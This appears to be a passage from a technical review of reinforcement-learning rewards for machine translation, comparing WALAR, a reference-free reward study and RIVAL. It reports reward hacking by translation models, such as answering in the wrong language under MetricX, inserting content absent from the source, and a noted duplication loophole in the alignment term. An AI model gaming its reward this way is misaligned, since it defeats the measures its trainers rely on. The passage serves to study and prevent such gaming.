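An output in the wrong language receives −25, the lowest possible MetricX score, so it can never beat one in the right language. The Tibetan reward lacks this guarantee. Checking characters would not distinguish Spanish from Portuguese, so Liu and colleagues use a program that identifies more than 1,600 languages. A second program finds and masks passages that switch into another language.

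$F_1$ measures how well the words of the source and the output align. A multilingual network computes an embedding for each word, and the program pairs source and output words that match each other closely enough. Precision is the number of pairs divided by the number of output words, so invented content lowers it. Recall is the number of pairs divided by the number of source words, so omissions lower it.

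Suppose each text has ten words and the program finds eight pairs. $F_1$ is 0.8, which adds 16 points to the reward. Adding five words with no counterpart in the source lowers $F_1$ to 0.64 and the reward by 3.2 points, a large penalty compared with the MetricX scores above.

Copied source words align perfectly, which would encourage the model to leave words untranslated, so the program masks them before computing $F_1$. The formula as printed has another weakness because it counts pairs instead of distinct words. If a translation were written out twice, each source word could pair with both copies, which would raise the term from 20 points to about 27 for a perfectly aligned sentence. The trained model doesn't seem to have exploited this, since its outputs were about as long as the references.

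### What each term contributed

Liu and colleagues tested the terms on LLaMAX3-8B, a language model covering more than 100 languages. The BLEU column reports a version of BLEU designed for many languages. The XCOMET scores here use a reference translation, and any output in the wrong language gets the minimum XCOMET score.

| Training reward | BLEU | XCOMET | Wrong language | Average length in tokens |
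|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 67.6 | 7.7% | 83 |
| MetricX | 2.4 | 0.1 | 92.4% | 40 |
| MetricX and language check | 13.0 | 71.9 | 4.0% | 79 |
| All three terms | 19.5 | 71.3 | 4.4% | 65 |

Training on MetricX alone left the model almost unable to translate into the requested language. The language check fixed this, but BLEU stayed below its starting value. Adding word alignment raised BLEU by more than 6 points and brought the output length close to the references' average of 62 tokens, but lowered XCOMET by 0.6 points.

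The weight of 20 is debatable. On validation data, a weight of 5 raised BLEU from 12.9 to 18.3 and gave the highest XCOMET score, 74.0. A weight of 20 added only another 1.4 BLEU and lowered XCOMET to 72.5, and a weight of 25 reduced BLEU to 16.7. Liu and colleagues chose 20 because they trusted BLEU more for low-resource languages and worried that training on one learned metric might inflate scores on another.

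Supervised training produced about 70% of WALAR's BLEU gain without reinforcement learning. The reference for each sentence was the translation with the highest WALAR reward among 32 samples. Other starting models improved less under WALAR, with Qwen3-8B gaining only 0.5 BLEU.

Native speakers compared WALAR's translations with those of the original LLaMAX model. From Azerbaijani into Portuguese, they preferred WALAR in 42% of cases and the original in 24%. From English into Kannada, the figures were 51% and 10%. This is good evidence that the complete reward helps, at least in these two directions. The speakers did not judge models trained with only some of the reward's terms, so the evidence that the word-alignment term helps comes from automatic scores.

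In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) used a simpler reward that needs no reference translations. They averaged COMET-Kiwi, a version of COMET that reads only the source and the translation, with the similarity between the source and output embeddings. They added no language check, but their starting model, NLLB-200, is a dedicated translation system and may be less prone than a general language model to answering in the wrong language.

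Translations into all 13 target languages improved on chrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words. Traditional Chinese gained 3.9 points with the smaller of two models, and human raters preferred the new translations in 68% of cases and the old ones in 8%. The raters had no clear preference in the other three languages they rated, where gains were 2 points or less.

Tibetan gained at most 3.0 points, and its chrF++ fell below 2 in a longer run of 10,000 steps. Garcia-Estrada and colleagues explain that the sampled translations ended up with nearly identical rewards, so GRPO divided by a standard deviation close to zero. Their formula adds 0.0001 to the standard deviation to prevent this, but if the standard deviation is also 0.0001, a reward just 0.0001 above average still produces an advantage of 0.5. Stopping early avoided the collapse, while changing the weight of the KL penalty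 made little difference in tests on Basque and Traditional Chinese.

### Retraining the reward model

Another approach is to update the reward as the translator changes. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *RIVAL*, developed this method for Chinese video subtitles after training with a fixed reward model had failed. In that first attempt, the reward model learned to distinguish GPT-4o's English translations from those of Qwen2.5-7B, the model they wanted to improve, and was right 99.5% of the time. During GRPO the reward kept rising, but Qwen's translations began to include sentences that were not in the source, and GPT-4o's ratings of them improved at first and then worsened.

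The reward model's high accuracy did not protect against gaming because it applied only to translations that Qwen wrote before training. Li and colleagues therefore collect new translations after each round of GRPO and retrain the reward model to distinguish them from GPT-4o's. They also keep some translations from earlier rounds so that the reward model can still detect earlier faults.

On subtitles, GPT-4o's average rating was 3.26 after the first round and 3.68 after one retraining, compared with 3.46 for supervised training. After a second retraining, the rating fell to 3.53 while COMET-Kiwi continued to rise slightly, so retraining did not make further optimisation safe. GPT-4o also wrote the translations that the model learned to imitate, so its ratings may be biased towards its own style.

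For news translation, they gave the reward model a second output that predicts a translation's BLEU score. This predictor needs reference translations when it is trained, but not during GRPO. Each cell below gives BLEU, then COMET-Kiwi.

| Training | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.5 / 65.4 | 25.6 / 68.6 |
| Supervised | 38.8 / 71.4 | 32.2 / 71.9 |
| Preference reward, round 1 | 33.3 / 69.6 | 28.3 / 69.9 |
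| Preference reward, round 3 | 30.1 / 71.9 | 26.7 / 73.3 |
| With predicted BLEU, round 1 | 34.8 / 69.1 | 29.5 / 70.2 |
| With predicted BLEU, round 3 | 39.4 / 72.6 | 33.4 / 73.6 |

These models also lost less of their earlier translation ability than the supervised one. On English–German, which was not in the training data, BLEU fell from 27.2 to 22.2 after supervised training, but only to 25.3 after three rounds with predicted BLEU as the reward. This agrees with the Tibetan result, which involved a different language and reward.

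### Falling BLEU: gaming or freer wording

With the preference reward alone, BLEU fell from round to round while COMET-Kiwi rose. Li and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was exploring better ways to express the meaning. Ye and colleagues saw the same pattern and called it reward hacking.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 sentence pairs from ten domains, including law, medicine and fiction. When the reward was COMET or COMET-Kiwi alone, that metric rose and BLEU fell rapidly. They write that the model produced vague paraphrases or copied words from the source. However, according to the caption of the graph they cite, translation quality improved under all the rewards, and nobody rated the translations from these runs.

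A drop in BLEU may or may not mean that translations got worse. Raters saw little difference in the output of the Japanese–English model trained with BLEURT, despite a large drop in BLEU, but they found the translations that Kovacs and colleagues selected with MetricX worse than before.

Ye and colleagues used COMET as the reward, so the rise in COMET scores shows only that training worked as intended. Li and colleagues did not train on COMET-Kiwi, so its rise is some evidence of better translation, though the metric may share faults with their reward model.

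Both groups then added BLEU to the reward. Ye and colleagues used the sum of BLEU and COMET, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and both rose. BLEU should rise once it is part of the reward, so this doesn't prove that the earlier model was gaming COMET. The final models also had a warm start on about 7,000 reasoning examples, which the COMET-only runs lacked.

The results from *RIVAL* are more informative. After three rounds, COMET-Kiwi was slightly higher with predicted BLEU in the reward than without it, in both translation directions. If BLEU had fallen because the model needed freer wording to convey the meaning, raising BLEU again should have lowered COMET-Kiwi. The model could evidently stay close to the references' wording without losing anything that COMET-Kiwi measures. A combined reward is therefore safer for these language pairs, even if the freer translations were acceptable.

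To find out whether models are gaming the score, researchers could look for particular faults, as Liu and colleagues did. In their runs with MetricX and the language check, XCOMET also rose as BLEU fell, which they attributed to added content. The outputs were long compared with the references, which supports this explanation, but the original model's outputs were slightly longer still, so length alone can't explain the fall in BLEU. For the models trained only on COMET, researchers could count the source words left untranslated, one of the two faults that Ye and colleagues describe. The other, vague paraphrase, is harder to count, and bilingual readers would need to compare translations from before and after the drop in BLEU.
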